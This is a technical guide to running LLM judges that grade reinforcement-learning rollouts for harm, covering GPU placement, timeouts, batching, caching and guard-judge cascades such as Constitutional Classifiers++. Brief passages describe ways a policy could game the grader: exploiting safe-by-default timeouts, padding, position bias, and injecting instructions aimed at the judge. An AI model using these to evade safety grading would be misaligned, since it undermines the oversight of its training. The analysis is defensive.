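A simple test can rule out many such splits in advance. Let W_p be the GPU-seconds of policy work in a step, W_g the GPU-seconds of grading, and N the total number of GPUs, of which n run only the judge. Taking turns on all the GPUs takes (W_p + W_g)/N seconds. With a split, the policy work alone takes at least W_p/(N − n). The split therefore has to be slower whenever

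$$\frac{W_g}{W_p + W_g} < \frac{n}{N} ,$$

that is, whenever grading's share of the work is smaller than the judge's share of the GPUs. In the trace, grading made up about 17% of the busy GPU time, but the judge had 33% of the GPUs.

The test assumes that the work divides evenly over any number of GPUs. This is roughly true for video, where every clip takes the same number of generation steps. It is less true for text, where a few long responses can leave many GPUs idle at the end of the rollout stage, and adding GPUs does not fix this. Splitting the GPUs can therefore lose less for text than the test implies, and a judge that shares the policy's GPUs can use some of the idle time.

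Peng and colleagues recovered the lost time by starting the update before the grades arrived. Each rollout contributes its advantage multiplied by a gradient that does not depend on the reward, so the policy GPUs can compute the gradient first and multiply by the advantage later. The algorithm also limits the size of each update, and the limit depends on whether the advantage is positive or negative. StageBreaker therefore keeps two versions of the gradient, one for each case, and discards one when the grade arrives. This takes little memory because the runs trained only a small set of added weights. Storing two full-size gradients for every rollout of a large language model would be impractical.

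StageBreaker also removed a duplicated computation and moved some policy work to the judge GPUs. With all three changes, it ran 1.19 to 1.32 times as fast as the default arrangement in the main tests. In the traced configuration, the judge GPUs were busy for 84% of the step.

RollArt, a system for training agents, also keeps the grader busy during updates. It trains on graded rollouts with one group of GPUs while another group continues to generate (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *ROLLART*). Generation, grading and training overlap, so a step takes roughly as long as the longest of the three instead of their sum. The drawback is that the policy learns from rollouts begun by a slightly older version of itself. RollArt discards any rollout that started more than one version ago. Allowing two versions sped up early progress, but the policy took slightly longer to reach the target score.

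Overlapping grading with generation barely speeds up training if grading was already a small part of each step. *Each Prompt Matters* (Shopee LLM Team, 2025) reports training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on 256 H100s, with responses of up to 32,000 tokens. Starting the grading as each response finished cut the time spent in the reward stage by about 85%, but the cumulative speedup of the run only went from 1.16 to 1.17, so the reward stage had taken only about 1% of the step. Converting generated tokens back into text for the graders had been a bigger bottleneck, accounting for up to 20 to 30% of the delay in some runs. Spreading that conversion over several CPU processes produced nearly all of the 1.16 speedup, and it is worth trying before buying more judge GPUs.

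The reward stage was also short in the RollPacker measurements, where grading with a 7B judge took 7% of the step, against 71% for generation and 22% for training. Overlapping grading completely with other work could therefore make that run at most 1.08 times as fast. Grading matters more once other improvements have shortened generation. RollPacker postpones the prompts that produce very long responses and runs them together in occasional separate rounds, which makes most rounds much shorter. Gao and colleagues found that, with this scheduling, asynchronous grading was 1.48, 1.35 and 1.18 times as fast as synchronous grading for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The largest policy, which had the smallest gain, also had the longest response limit. These runs mixed judge-graded tasks with code tests, which can be slow to run, so the judge accounts for only part of the gain.

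### Where to run the judge

*Dedicated GPUs* are the simplest choice because the judge never competes with the policy for memory, but they are often idle. RollPacker describes systems that reserve about 25% of their GPUs for the judge, and reports 22.6% average utilization on the GPU of a 7B judge. In RollArt, four H800s ran a 7B judge while another 28 generated rollouts, and the judge's four averaged 7.4% utilization. Both judges had much more GPU capacity than their average load required, although a smaller pool would take longer to clear a burst of finished rollouts.

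*Sharing the policy's GPUs* avoids reserving any for the judge. RollPacker runs the policy and the judge on each GPU at once, using NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) to divide the processor between them. To save GPU memory, it keeps most of the judge's layers in the host computer's memory and copies each one to the GPU shortly before it is needed. Training steps ran up to 1.25 times as fast as they did when the models shared GPUs without MPS. However, MPS does not guarantee isolation between programs, so a fault in the judge could also stop the policy. The tests also used a small judge. One with hundreds of gigabytes of weights would take much longer to copy in and would leave less room for the policy's responses in progress.

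*A local reward cluster* is a set of judge servers on the developer's own hardware that several runs can use. ROLL, the training framework that RollPacker extends, sends each finished response to separate reward workers while generation continues, and those workers can run on such a cluster. Weng and colleagues used a judge service shared in this way. A cluster suits a laboratory with many runs at different stages, since one run can send rollouts for grading while another updates its policy. The cluster still needs enough capacity for the combined burst of rollouts when several runs finish generating together.

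*Serverless grading* leaves this sharing to a cloud platform, which starts copies of the judge when calls arrive and stops them afterwards. RollArt compared it with a local judge on 16 H800 GPUs, running three mathematics jobs at once. Both setups used eight GPUs for training. The local setup used four of the remaining GPUs to generate rollouts and four to run a 7B judge, while the serverless setup used all eight to generate rollouts. Average rollout time, including grading, was 158 seconds with the local judge and 77 seconds with serverless grading.

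Most of that gain probably came from the four extra GPUs. Doubling the number of GPUs generating rollouts would by itself cut 158 seconds to about 79. The comparison also leaves out the cost of the serverless judge. The network added 0.01 seconds to the average call and 2.1 seconds to the slowest, so remote grading need not be slow. GPU utilization rose from 6% to 88%.

*An external API* needs no judge hardware, but the provider's limits determine μ. Suppose the software allows 64 simultaneous requests, as in one of NVIDIA's example configurations, and each verdict takes ten seconds. The judge returns 6.4 verdicts a second, so 2,048 calls take 320 seconds, over twice the 150 seconds of generation in the earlier example. Finishing in 150 seconds would take about 137 simultaneous requests. A provider may also limit tokens per minute. At 2,500 tokens per call, one step uses 5.1 million tokens,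 so finishing in 150 seconds would require a limit of at least 2 million tokens a minute. Retries count towards both limits and are most frequent when the provider is already overloaded.

Given these measurements, a guard or small judge usually belongs on shared GPUs or in a shared service, because it cannot keep dedicated GPUs busy. Dedicated GPUs make more sense for a large judge that grades every rollout of a big run, if grading is a large share of the work.

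### Signs of an undersized grader

- **A growing queue.** The most useful number is how many finished rollouts still lack a grade when the last one finishes generating. Dividing it by μ gives the remaining wait. In the study by Weng and colleagues, the slower judge handled about 2.1 responses a second at full load. Even if it had been busy from the first second, it would have graded about 320 of the 512 by the end of generation, leaving over 90 seconds of work. When generation continues during updates, a queue that is longer at every step means that the grader will never catch up.
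- **An idle trainer.** The training GPUs have finished one update and are waiting for the next graded batch. The cause may lie elsewhere, however. In a production run on more than 3,000 GPUs, Gao and colleagues found that RollArt's trainer was idle for up to 62% of an iteration while it waited for enough trajectories. More judges would not have helped if the trajectories were unfinished. The grader is to blame only when finished rollouts are waiting for grades.
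- **Timeouts.** When a saturated judge causes timeouts, NVIDIA recommends sending fewer requests at once or adding capacity. Immediate retries can make saturation worse, because the judge may still be working on the abandoned request when the new one arrives.

Average utilization can hide a shortage of judge capacity. A judge that is busy for only 30% of a step may still be too small if most rollouts finish within the same few seconds. Queue length and waiting time need to be measured every few seconds, but a daily utilization figure is enough to spot a pool that is too big.

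### Timeouts and default scores

Some grader calls will fail, and the software has to decide what to give the optimizer when they do. In many kinds of training, a timeout should earn a reward of zero. RollPacker, for example, stops a code test and gives the response zero if the test runs more than 1.5 times as long as the slowest correct answer so far, with a minimum cutoff of 2 seconds and a maximum of 30. A program that exceeds the cutoff is probably wrong, so the timeout is evidence about the response.

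A timeout on a harm call mostly reflects the judge's workload. Failed calls usually default to a reward of zero. If the reward is the negative of the harm score, zero is the best possible reward, so a response whose call timed out is scored as perfectly safe.

In the cleaning-products example from the first section, A is the harmless list (harm score 0.0) and D explains how to produce the toxic gas (0.9). The table gives the leave-one-out advantage of whichever rollout timed out.

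| What the software does after a timeout | D's advantage if D timed out | A's advantage if A timed out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct grade, for comparison | −0.80 | +0.40 |
| Records harm of 0 ("safe") | +0.10 | +0.40 |
| Records harm of 0.5 | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| Records harm of 1 ("harmful") | −0.90 | −0.60 |
| Leaves the rollout out of the group | no update | no update |

If timeouts default to "safe", training makes the instructions for producing the gas more likely. The effect can also build up over a run. Long rollouts take longer to read and often longer to judge, so they time out more. If every timeout earns the best possible score, training will reinforce whatever causes timeouts, such as padding or convoluted text, in harmful and harmless answers alike.

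Recording "harmful" avoids this but penalizes good answers whenever the judge is overloaded. Weng and colleagues use a similarly cautious default for their checking programs. If a checker still fails after several retries, they count the requirement as unmet. This is reasonable for a word count, where checker failures should be rare. In a harm reward, penalizing responses that an overloaded judge fails to grade would train the policy to avoid long answers, and perhaps to refuse, since refusals are short and quick to grade.

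A neutral score of 0.5 is still an invented grade. It halves the push against D and turns A's positive advantage negative. Like any grading error, it also distorts the advantages of the rest of the group.

The safest approach is to record a failed judge call as a missing grade. NVIDIA's *nemo_gym.judge*, a reference page for the NeMo Gym software, describes such a failure as "a distinct outcome, not a wrong answer". NVIDIA's over-refusal judge scores failed calls and unclear replies the same way, which the company now advises against. In newer servers, the software tags the record of a failed call, writes it to a separate file and leaves it out of the summary statistics. The developer can retry the grading later without generating the response again. A judge's reply with no clear verdict still counts as a real result.

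The tagged record still contains a reward of 0.0, so under a harm reward where zero is best, training code that ignores the tag would treat the rollout as perfectly safe. Storing an empty value would make such code fail visibly. Before a run, a developer can test how the code handles missing grades by switching the judge off for one step and checking that no rollout receives an advantage from them.

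When a judge call fails during the run, a workable approach is to retry once after a short delay, preferably on another copy of the judge. If the retry also fails, the trainer can drop the rollout and recompute the baseline from the rest of its group. If fewer than two graded rollouts remain, it has to drop the whole group. A guard's score can replace the missing one if the guard's scale matches the judge's. Otherwise the rollout's advantage partly reflects which model graded it.

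Dropping rollouts can also bias training. If the judge times out mainly on long answers, long harmful answers go unpunished, and the policy may drift towards them even without a reward for doing so. The failure rate therefore needs to be broken down by response length and topic. Even a low overall rate can matter. In a step with 2,048 rollouts, a 1% failure rate means about 20 missing grades. If 1% of the rollouts are seriously harmful, the step has only about 20 harmful rollouts, which provide most of the training signal under a tail objective. When failures concentrate in long or high-risk rollouts, pausing the run until the judge catches up is better than continuing without their grades.

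## Batching, caching and shortening judge calls

The number of judge GPUs a run needs is proportional to the GPU time per call, and developers can often cut that time severalfold without replacing the judge. Batching and caching barely affect the verdicts. Shortening the judge's reasoning can save more GPU time, but it can also raise or lower the judge's accuracy.

### A test set for cheaper grading

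A few hundred held-out rollouts are enough for a basic test of every measure below. Using complete groups, such as 20 groups of 16 (320 rollouts), lets the developer compare advantages as well as scores. The set needs careful human labels and far more harmful rollouts than the policy normally produces. If 1% of rollouts are harmful, a random sample of 320 contains about three, too few to measure missed harms. Even with 100 harmful rollouts, the measured catch rate of a judge that catches 90% of them has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Comparing the old and new verdicts on each rollout reveals smaller changes than comparing overall catch rates.

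A judge can also grade the same rollout differently on different calls. Weng and colleagues took 100 prompts with 16 fixed responses each and graded every response ten times. The sign of a response's advantage flipped 18.6% of the time, or 11.8% when they added checking programs. Those prompts tested instruction following, so the rate for harm could be quite different. To measure it, a developer can grade the test set twice with the current judge. A setup that uses less compute is acceptable if switching to it flips about as many signs as grading again with the current judge, without missing more harm or raising more false alarms.

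### Continuous batching

A fixed batch of verdicts lasts as long as its longest one. If 15 verdicts take 200 tokens each and one takes 2,000, the batch runs for 2,000 passes and 84% of its capacity goes to waste. *Continuous batching*, which Hugging Face's *Continuous batching architecture* describes, avoids this by refilling the batch as it runs:

1. The server admits waiting requests until the batch is full, and reads their inputs.
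2. Each pass through the model adds one token to every verdict in progress.
3. After each pass, the scheduler removes finished requests and frees their memory.
4. Waiting requests take the free places before the next pass.

Modern serving software such as vLLM works this way, so the developer mainly has to send enough requests at once. *llm deployment*, a personal benchmark page, shows the effect for a model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, on one B200 GPU. Each request had about 350 input tokens and 256 output tokens.

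| Simultaneous requests | Output tokens per second | Median time per call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 589 | 1.7 s |
| 8 | 991 | 2.1 s |
| 16 | 1,725 | 2.4 s |
| 32 | 2,652 | 3.1 s |
| 64 | 4,000 | 4.1 s |

With 16 times as many requests in progress, the GPU produced 6.8 times as many tokens, but each call took 2.3 times as long. That delay may be unacceptable in a chat product, where a person is waiting for each answer. A trainer has to wait for all of a step's grades anyway, so the time for a single call matters only for the last few rollouts. By then fewer requests are usually in progress, so the remaining calls run faster.

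SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100* found that each GPU processed more tokens in total when users received them more slowly. With inputs of about 8,000 tokens and outputs of 1,000, each GPU processed 2,558 input and output tokens a second when every user received 200 tokens a second, and 8,973 when every user received 50. At the slower setting, a 1,000-token verdict takes 20 seconds to write instead of five, but each GPU delivers 3.5 times as many verdicts. To grade 2,048 such inputs in 150 seconds, a developer would need about 14 fully busy GPUs at the slower setting and nearly 50 at the faster one.

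Increasing the batch size eventually stops raising throughput. In *Mind the Memory Gap*, Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025) measured 225 tokens a second for a 2.7-billion-parameter model at batch size 1 and 7,607 at batch size 256, so a batch 256 times as large gave only 34 times the throughput. Run time hardly changed up to a batch size of 32, then rose in proportion to batch size.

The limit comes from the stored attention states, which the GPU fetches separately for each request. *SLIM* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2026) profiled a 7B model on an H100. With 258 short requests, the attention step used 92% of the memory bandwidth but under 1% of the peak arithmetic rate. Four requests with 16,384 input tokens each were enough to use 87% of the bandwidth. A judge of long agent trajectories may therefore reach its limit with a handful of calls in progress, while a judge of chat answers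 can handle hundreds.

The developer can choose the number of simultaneous requests by doubling it until throughput barely rises. Batch size can slightly change rounding in the model's arithmetic, which may flip a very close verdict. The developer can check whether this matters by grading the test set once at batch size 1 and once under full load.

### Prefix caching

A model computes an attention state for each token that depends only on that token and the ones before it, so two calls that begin with the same text have the same states for that beginning. *Prefix caching* stores these states after the first call and reuses them in later ones. The match ends at the first different token, so a timestamp at the top of the judge's prompt would make the cache useless.

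The judge's input should therefore be ordered from the most to the least widely shared text, with the rulebook first, then the user's prompt, then the rollout. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) uses a compatible layout, with the rulebook in the system message and the content to classify after it.

Suppose the rulebook has 2,000 tokens, the user's prompt has 300, and the group has 16 rollouts of 700 tokens each. Each call then has 3,000 input tokens. If the rulebook comes first, the table assumes it is already cached.

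| Order of the judge's input | Input tokens computed for the group |
| --- | --- |
| Any order, no cache | 48,000 |
| Rulebook, prompt, rollout | 11,500 |
| Prompt, rulebook, rollout | 13,500 |
| Rulebook, rollout, prompt | 16,000 |
| Rollout first | 48,000 |

In the best order, the judge computes the prompt once (300 tokens) and each rollout once (11,200 tokens in total), which saves 76% of the input. For the first group of the run, the judge also computes the rulebook, which brings the total to 13,500 tokens.

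The GPU time this saves depends on the length of the judge's output. The next table uses the judge with 37 billion active parameters from the earlier example and assumes the same utilization.

| Output per verdict | GPU-seconds per group, no cache | With cache | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 tokens | 9.1 | 2.4 | 74% |
| 1,000 tokens | 32.6 | 25.8 | 21% |
| 4,000 tokens | 103.6 | 96.8 | 7% |

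Caching removes the same 6.8 GPU-seconds in every row, but the judge still has to decode its reasoning. Recasens and colleagues similarly found that longer inputs added less than 2 seconds to a batch's run time, while generating 2,048 output tokens brought it to 26 seconds.

When a judge grades each item of a long checklist in a separate call, it becomes better to put the criterion after the rollout. Suppose there are ten criteria of 50 tokens each and a rollout of 700 tokens, and the general instructions and user's prompt are already cached. With the criterion after the rollout, the server computes the rollout once and then 500 tokens of criteria, or 1,200 tokens in total. With the criterion before the rollout, it computes the rollout ten times, or 7,000 tokens.

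If the judge runs on several servers, the calls for one group should go to the same server, because otherwise each server has to process the prompt separately. *Reducing Rollout Bottlenecks in Reinforcement Learning with NVIDIA Dynamo* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes routing that weighs cache reuse against each server's workload. It is designed for generating rollouts, where attempts at the same task also begin with the same text, but the principle applies to judges too.

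Caching should not affect accuracy, apart from rounding, but rearranging the prompt can, so the developer should grade the test set with both layouts. The length of the rulebook is also worth testing. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-safeguard can handle rulebooks of about 10,000 tokens, but that early tests suggest 400 to 600 tokens works best. Putting several rulebooks into one prompt caused small but meaningful losses of accuracy. Once the rulebook is cached, shortening it saves little compute, but it may still improve the grades.

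### Stored scores

Prefix caching makes a judge call cheaper, while storing finished scores can avoid the call altogether. A stored score is valid only if three things match:

- **The text.** The prompt and rollout must be identical, down to the last character. A near match is not good enough, because changing one quantity or ingredient can turn a harmless answer into a dangerous one.
- **The grader version.** This includes the weights, numerical precision, template and reasoning settings. An API model name may start to refer to a newer model during a run. Weng and colleagues avoided this when generating their grading criteria by calling a dated snapshot of GPT-5.
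- **The rulebook.** Any edit makes the old scores invalid, even if it seems to concern a different topic.

New rollouts rarely repeat earlier ones exactly. Even if the policy assigned 99% probability to each token it chose, it would produce the same 700-token response only about once in 1,100 attempts. At the sampling temperature of 1.0 that Weng and colleagues used, most responses are far less predictable. Short stock refusals do recur, but they also take the least compute to grade.

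Stored scores are more useful after a crash, when the software may need to process the same saved rollouts again. They also save money when a developer repeatedly analyzes a fixed set. But storing a score makes a random grading error permanent. If the judge wrongly marks a common refusal as harmful, every later copy gets the same penalty. A developer can estimate the saving by counting exact repeats over a few training steps, and can regrade a few hundred stored rollouts to check whether the judge still gives them the same scores.

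### Scoring from the verdict token

A judge does not have to write out its reasoning, or even finish its answer, to provide a score. The software can end the judge's input just before the verdict and read the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible next tokens. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for yes/no verdicts. For harm, it becomes

$$s = \frac{\sum_{v \in V_{\text{harmful}}} q(v)}{\sum_{v \in V_{\text{harmful}}} q(v) + \sum_{v \in V_{\text{safe}}} q(v)} ,$$

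where q(v) is the probability of token v, and each set V contains the different spellings of one label. Two rollouts with scores of 0.55 and 0.98 would usually both get the label "harmful", but the probabilities show which is the clearer case. That breaks the tie in a group where every label is the same. This method requires access to token probabilities, which some APIs don't provide or limit to the 20 likeliest tokens.

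With caching, replacing 1,000 tokens of reasoning with a single verdict token would cut the compute in the example from 25.8 GPU-seconds per group to just over 2. Removing the reasoning can also make the grades more useful. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared safety classifiers with and without reasoning. It set each cutoff so that at most 1% of safe texts were flagged, then measured how many unsafe texts the classifier caught.

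| Model and type of score | Caught without reasoning | Caught with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B trained for safety, verdict token | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| QwQ-32B, verdict token | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| QwQ-32B, confidence stated as a number | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Reasoning improved overall accuracy but pushed the probabilities towards 0 or 1 for both right and wrong verdicts. In one case, the probability that a safe input was "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. A cutoff high enough to exclude such an error would also miss real harms.

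This matters for training because most rollouts are harmless. At its normal cutoff, the 8B model with reasoning caught 76.9% of unsafe texts and flagged 15.3% of safe ones. If 10 of 1,000 rollouts were harmful, it would catch about eight and wrongly flag about 150, and the false flags would dominate a tail objective. At the stricter cutoff, with about 10 false alarms, the same model would catch four harmful rollouts without reasoning but only one or two with it.

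Scores on a scale show a similar pattern. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the judge's most likely score with the average of all possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When Llama 3.1 8B scored each response separately and the average was used, removing written reasoning raised its accuracy on the safety questions from 73.0% to 80.8%. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed (90.3% to 89.7%). The average helps partly by breaking ties. Without reasoning, the 8B model's most likely scores tied on 35% of all response pairs, and the average still got 69% of those pairs right.

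These models are older or fairly small, so the results may not carry over to a strong 2026 judge with a detailed rulebook. Reasoning can also help at strict cutoffs. Chegini and colleagues found that QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported claims in a COVID-19 dataset with reasoning and 26.6% without. OpenAI says that asking gpt-oss-safeguard for a rationale makes it reason more carefully and catch details it misses with simpler output formats. A direct verdict is a sensible default for clear categories of harm, but reasoning may be worth the extra compute when several rules interact.

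### Using less reasoning

There are several options between full reasoning and none:

- **Low effort.** OpenAI recommends setting gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning effort to low instead of imposing a hard limit on output tokens. A hard limit can cut the judge off before it reaches a verdict, which leaves a missing grade.
- **A cap followed by a forced verdict.** When the judge reaches the cap, the software adds the start of the verdict and reads the label probabilities. Chegini and colleagues used this technique to track how verdicts changed during reasoning. A cap of 250 tokens would cut the example's cached cost from 25.8 to about 8 GPU-seconds per group. Cutting off the reasoning could also remove the point that would have changed the verdict, so the cap needs testing at several lengths.
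- **Reasoning only for important criteria.** Weng and colleagues disabled reasoning for criteria with a weight of 1 or 2, and saw no noticeable loss of quality in preliminary trials. An error on such a criterion has little effect on the total score. In a harm rulebook, a rule about a rare but severe hazard should keep its reasoning however seldom it applies.
- **Averaging both modes.** An equal average of the scores with and without reasoning caught 79.2% on the COVID-19 dataset, more than either alone. This costs slightly more than reasoning alone, since the direct verdict can reuse most of the cached input. Chegini and colleagues tested it on unsupported claims, not on harm.

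Prompt wording can also help. Chegini and colleagues told QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. With reasoning and a 1% false alarm rate, the share of unsafe ToxicChat texts it caught rose from 21.5% to 40.1%.

To compare these options, the developer should set each one's cutoff to give the same false-alarm rate and then count missed harms. With 220 harmless rollouts in the test set, a 1% rate allows only two false alarms, so chance would largely determine the cutoff. A 5% rate allows 11 and gives a steadier comparison. Testing at 1% would require a thousand or more harmless rollouts, but these are easy to collect.

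### Several rollouts in one prompt

A judge can also grade a whole group in one call. Without caching, this cuts the example's input from 48,000 tokens to 13,500. With a cached rulebook, the judge processes 11,500 new tokens whether it grades the group in one call or 16, so grouping then saves much only if the judge reasons at length. One shared 4,000-token analysis would take about 8 GPU-seconds per group, compared with 25.8 for 16 separate 1,000-token analyses.

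A strong judge can be more accurate when it compares responses than when it scores them separately. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed with human preferences on 86.8% of pairs when it directly ranked six responses, against 83.2% when it scored each one separately. But direct ranking also had the most *position bias*, meaning that a response's place in the prompt affected its rank. Smaller judges can do very badly at comparisons. Prometheus 2, a 7B judge, scored 81.6% when it rated responses separately but 33.4%, worse than guessing, when it had to name the better of two without reasoning. Wang and colleagues recommend that small judges score one response at a time.

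In training, position bias can turn into length bias. If the software lists rollouts in the order they finish, short ones come first, and the policy may learn to write whatever length gets the best position. Shuffling the rollouts prevents this length bias but leaves random errors. Grading each group in two different orders and averaging the scores reduces those errors but nearly doubles the compute.

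The grades also stop being independent, so a mild answer may look worse beside harmless ones than beside a recipe for poison. If the judge is too harsh by the same amount on every rollout in the group, the error cancels out when the software subtracts the baseline, but a distortion that affects only some of the rollouts does not. Ranking also puts some answer last even when all 16 are harmless. One rollout that contains instructions aimed at the judge could corrupt the grades of all the others, and one failed call loses the grades for the entire group. The judge also cannot start until the last rollout is finished, which removes most of the benefit of asynchronous grading.

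For a harm reward, it is usually better to grade each rollout in a separate call with a cached rulebook. A developer who still wants to grade several rollouts in one call can run each test group in four random orders and measure how much a rollout's score changes with its position. The developer can also replace one harmless rollout in a group of 16 with a clearly dangerous one and check whether the other 15 scores change, which would show that the rollouts are not being scored independently.

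## Designing a cascade: what to escalate and how often

Once each judge call uses as little compute as possible, the remaining way to save is to make fewer calls. A cascade does this by using a guard or an activation probe as a first stage, which escalates only some rollouts to the judge. The developer has to choose which rollouts to escalate and how many.

Nearly all published cascades filter the traffic of deployed models or grade fixed benchmarks. The same compute calculations apply to training, but the cascades may not be as accurate there.

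### The cost equation

The average cost of grading one rollout is

$$C = C_1 + e\,C_2 ,$$

where C₁ is the cost of a first-stage call, C₂ the cost of a judge call, and e the escalation rate. Judging everything costs C₂ per rollout, so the cascade is cheaper whenever

$$e < 1 - \frac{C_1}{C_2} .$$

The 8B guard from the earlier example uses 0.06 GPU-seconds per call and the judge uses 1.78, so the cascade uses less compute than judging every rollout if it escalates fewer than 97% of them. At a 10% escalation rate, it uses 0.24 GPU-seconds per rollout, 13% of what judging every rollout would use. The judge would need four GPUs instead of 35, and the guard would need two.

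The two stages use the same amount of compute when the escalation rate e equals C₁/C₂, which is 3.4% here. Above that rate, the judge uses most of the compute, so the developer saves most by escalating less or shortening the judge's reasoning. Below it, reducing the first stage's compute helps more.

C₂ has to be the judge's average compute per rollout that the guard escalates. If the guard mostly escalates long answers, an average over all rollouts will underestimate the compute the judge uses.

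### Constitutional Classifiers++

The best-documented cascade is Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues tested two versions. In the first, the first-stage model escalated about 10% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The first-stage model was about a third as large as that classifier and used about a third as much compute.

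With C₂ set to 1, this cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units of compute. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier it replaced. A newer second-stage model accounted for a factor of 3, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade. The equation predicts 2.3, and rounding in the published figures could explain much of the gap.

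Halving the escalation rate would have saved only about 12% of the compute, because the first stage used most of it. The second version therefore replaced the first stage with a linear probe that uses almost no compute. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, so total compute fell from 0.43 to about 0.055, consistent with the reported eightfold cut. With the old first stage, the same escalation rate would have required 0.39.

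The table compares these systems with the previous generation, which checked prompts and responses separately. The last column counts the serious vulnerabilities that human testers found.

| System | Relative compute overhead | Refusals on production traffic | Vulnerabilities per million test queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Single classifier reading the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
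| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe cascade | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The first cascade used more than 80% less compute than the single classifier, without an obvious loss of robustness. The last column is weak evidence for ranking the systems because testers found so few vulnerabilities, five in the two-stage cascade and one in the probe cascade. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system would add about 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4 traffic, whereas the original Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7%.

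A flag from the first stage leads only to a second check, so a false alarm there uses extra compute but doesn't block the user. Cunningham and colleagues could therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from internal testing. They set the second stage's threshold so that the larger classifier, used alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

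The final system also uses the first-stage score after escalation. On a log-odds scale, it adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the second classifier's score. The probe's scores were less correlated with the large classifier's scores than the small classifier's scores were, so averaging in the probe could correct some of the large classifier's errors.

### Three escalation rules

Suppose a batch has 10,000 rollouts and 1% of them are harmful. The guard catches 90% of the harmful rollouts and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It therefore raises 90 correct flags and 198 false alarms, 288 in total.

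**Escalating everything flagged** is the rule in Constitutional Classifiers++. The judge reads 288 rollouts, or 2.9% of the batch. If it makes no mistakes, all 198 false alarms disappear, but the 10 harmful rollouts that the guard missed still count as safe. The cascade therefore can't catch more harm than the guard does, and it catches less if the judge clears any harmful rollouts. For example, if the judge recognizes 95% of the 90 harmful rollouts it sees, the cascade misses 14 or 15 instead of 10.

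**A cascade can escalate a band of uncertain scores.** Rollouts that the guard scores below a lower threshold count as safe, those above an upper threshold count as harmful, and the judge reads those in between. The judge can catch some of the guard's misses this way, because the band includes rollouts that the guard scored as probably safe.

Suppose the guard in the example flags every score above 0.5, and its scores have this distribution:

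| Guard score | Harmless rollouts | Harmful rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.1 | 9,300 | 3 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 402 | 7 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 150 | 20 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 48 | 70 |

With a perfect judge, the options compare as follows.

| Rollouts the judge reads | Judge calls | False alarms left | Harms missed | GPU-seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 198 | 10 | 600 |
| Scores above 0.5 (all flags) | 288 | 0 | 10 | 1,110 |
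| Scores from 0.1 to 0.9 (a band) | 579 | 48 | 3 | 1,630 |
| Scores above 0.1 | 697 | 0 | 3 | 1,840 |
| All 10,000, without a guard | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 17,800 |

When harm is rare, even the guard's highest scores include many harmless rollouts, so escalating everything above 0.1 is better here than using a band with an upper limit. The upper limit saves 118 judge calls but leaves 48 false alarms.

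Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 adds 409 calls and finds seven more harmful rollouts, or one for every 58 calls. The remaining three harmful rollouts are among 9,303 low-scoring ones, so finding them would take about 3,100 calls each. A developer can make the same table from a labelled test set and stop lowering the threshold when finding another harmful rollout takes more calls than it is worth.

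**A cascade can escalate everything on a risky topic.** For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find content on the topic, which its Safety Reasoner then reviews. Recognizing that a text is about biology is easier than judging whether it is harmful, so a small classifier can catch nearly all of the relevant content. A subtly harmful answer can then reach the judge even if a guard would have classified it as safe.

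This rule can use a lot of compute because most text about biology is harmless. Safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of compute in some of OpenAI's launches. OpenAI often starts a launch with stricter rules and relatively heavy use of the Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the rules as it learns more about the risks.

The escalation rate also depends on the mix of prompts. If 5% of the prompts in a general chat run concern biology, a biology topic filter sends about 5% of the rollouts to the judge. In a run made up of biology safety prompts, the filter would send nearly all of them and save almost no compute.

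### How well bands work

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested a cascade on prompts that might be asking Google's Gemini for help with cyberattacks. A probe scored every prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged those with scores between two thresholds. The weighted error was 2.64% for the probe alone and 2.04% for Flash alone. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash brought the error below both, although the error bars were wide.

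A cascade can be more accurate than either of its stages if they make different mistakes. The probe wrongly flagged fewer harmless cybersecurity questions than Flash (6.7% against 14.1%) but missed more multi-turn attacks (26% against 13.5%). Sending more prompts to Flash reduced the error only up to a point, then raised it, presumably because Flash's wrong verdicts replaced correct ones from the probe.

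Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade had lower error than Flash at about one fiftieth of the cost. The cost equation gives about one twelfth for a nearly free probe that escalates 8% of prompts. The reported cost may be lower because it comes from a setting that escalates only about 2%, or because the escalated prompts were much shorter than average. Some test prompts had around a million tokens, so a few of them could account for most of the cost.

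The best thresholds also depend on how the developer weighs errors. In this test, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. That weighting suits a product where false alarms annoy users, but a harm reward may need to give misses much more weight, which would lower both thresholds.

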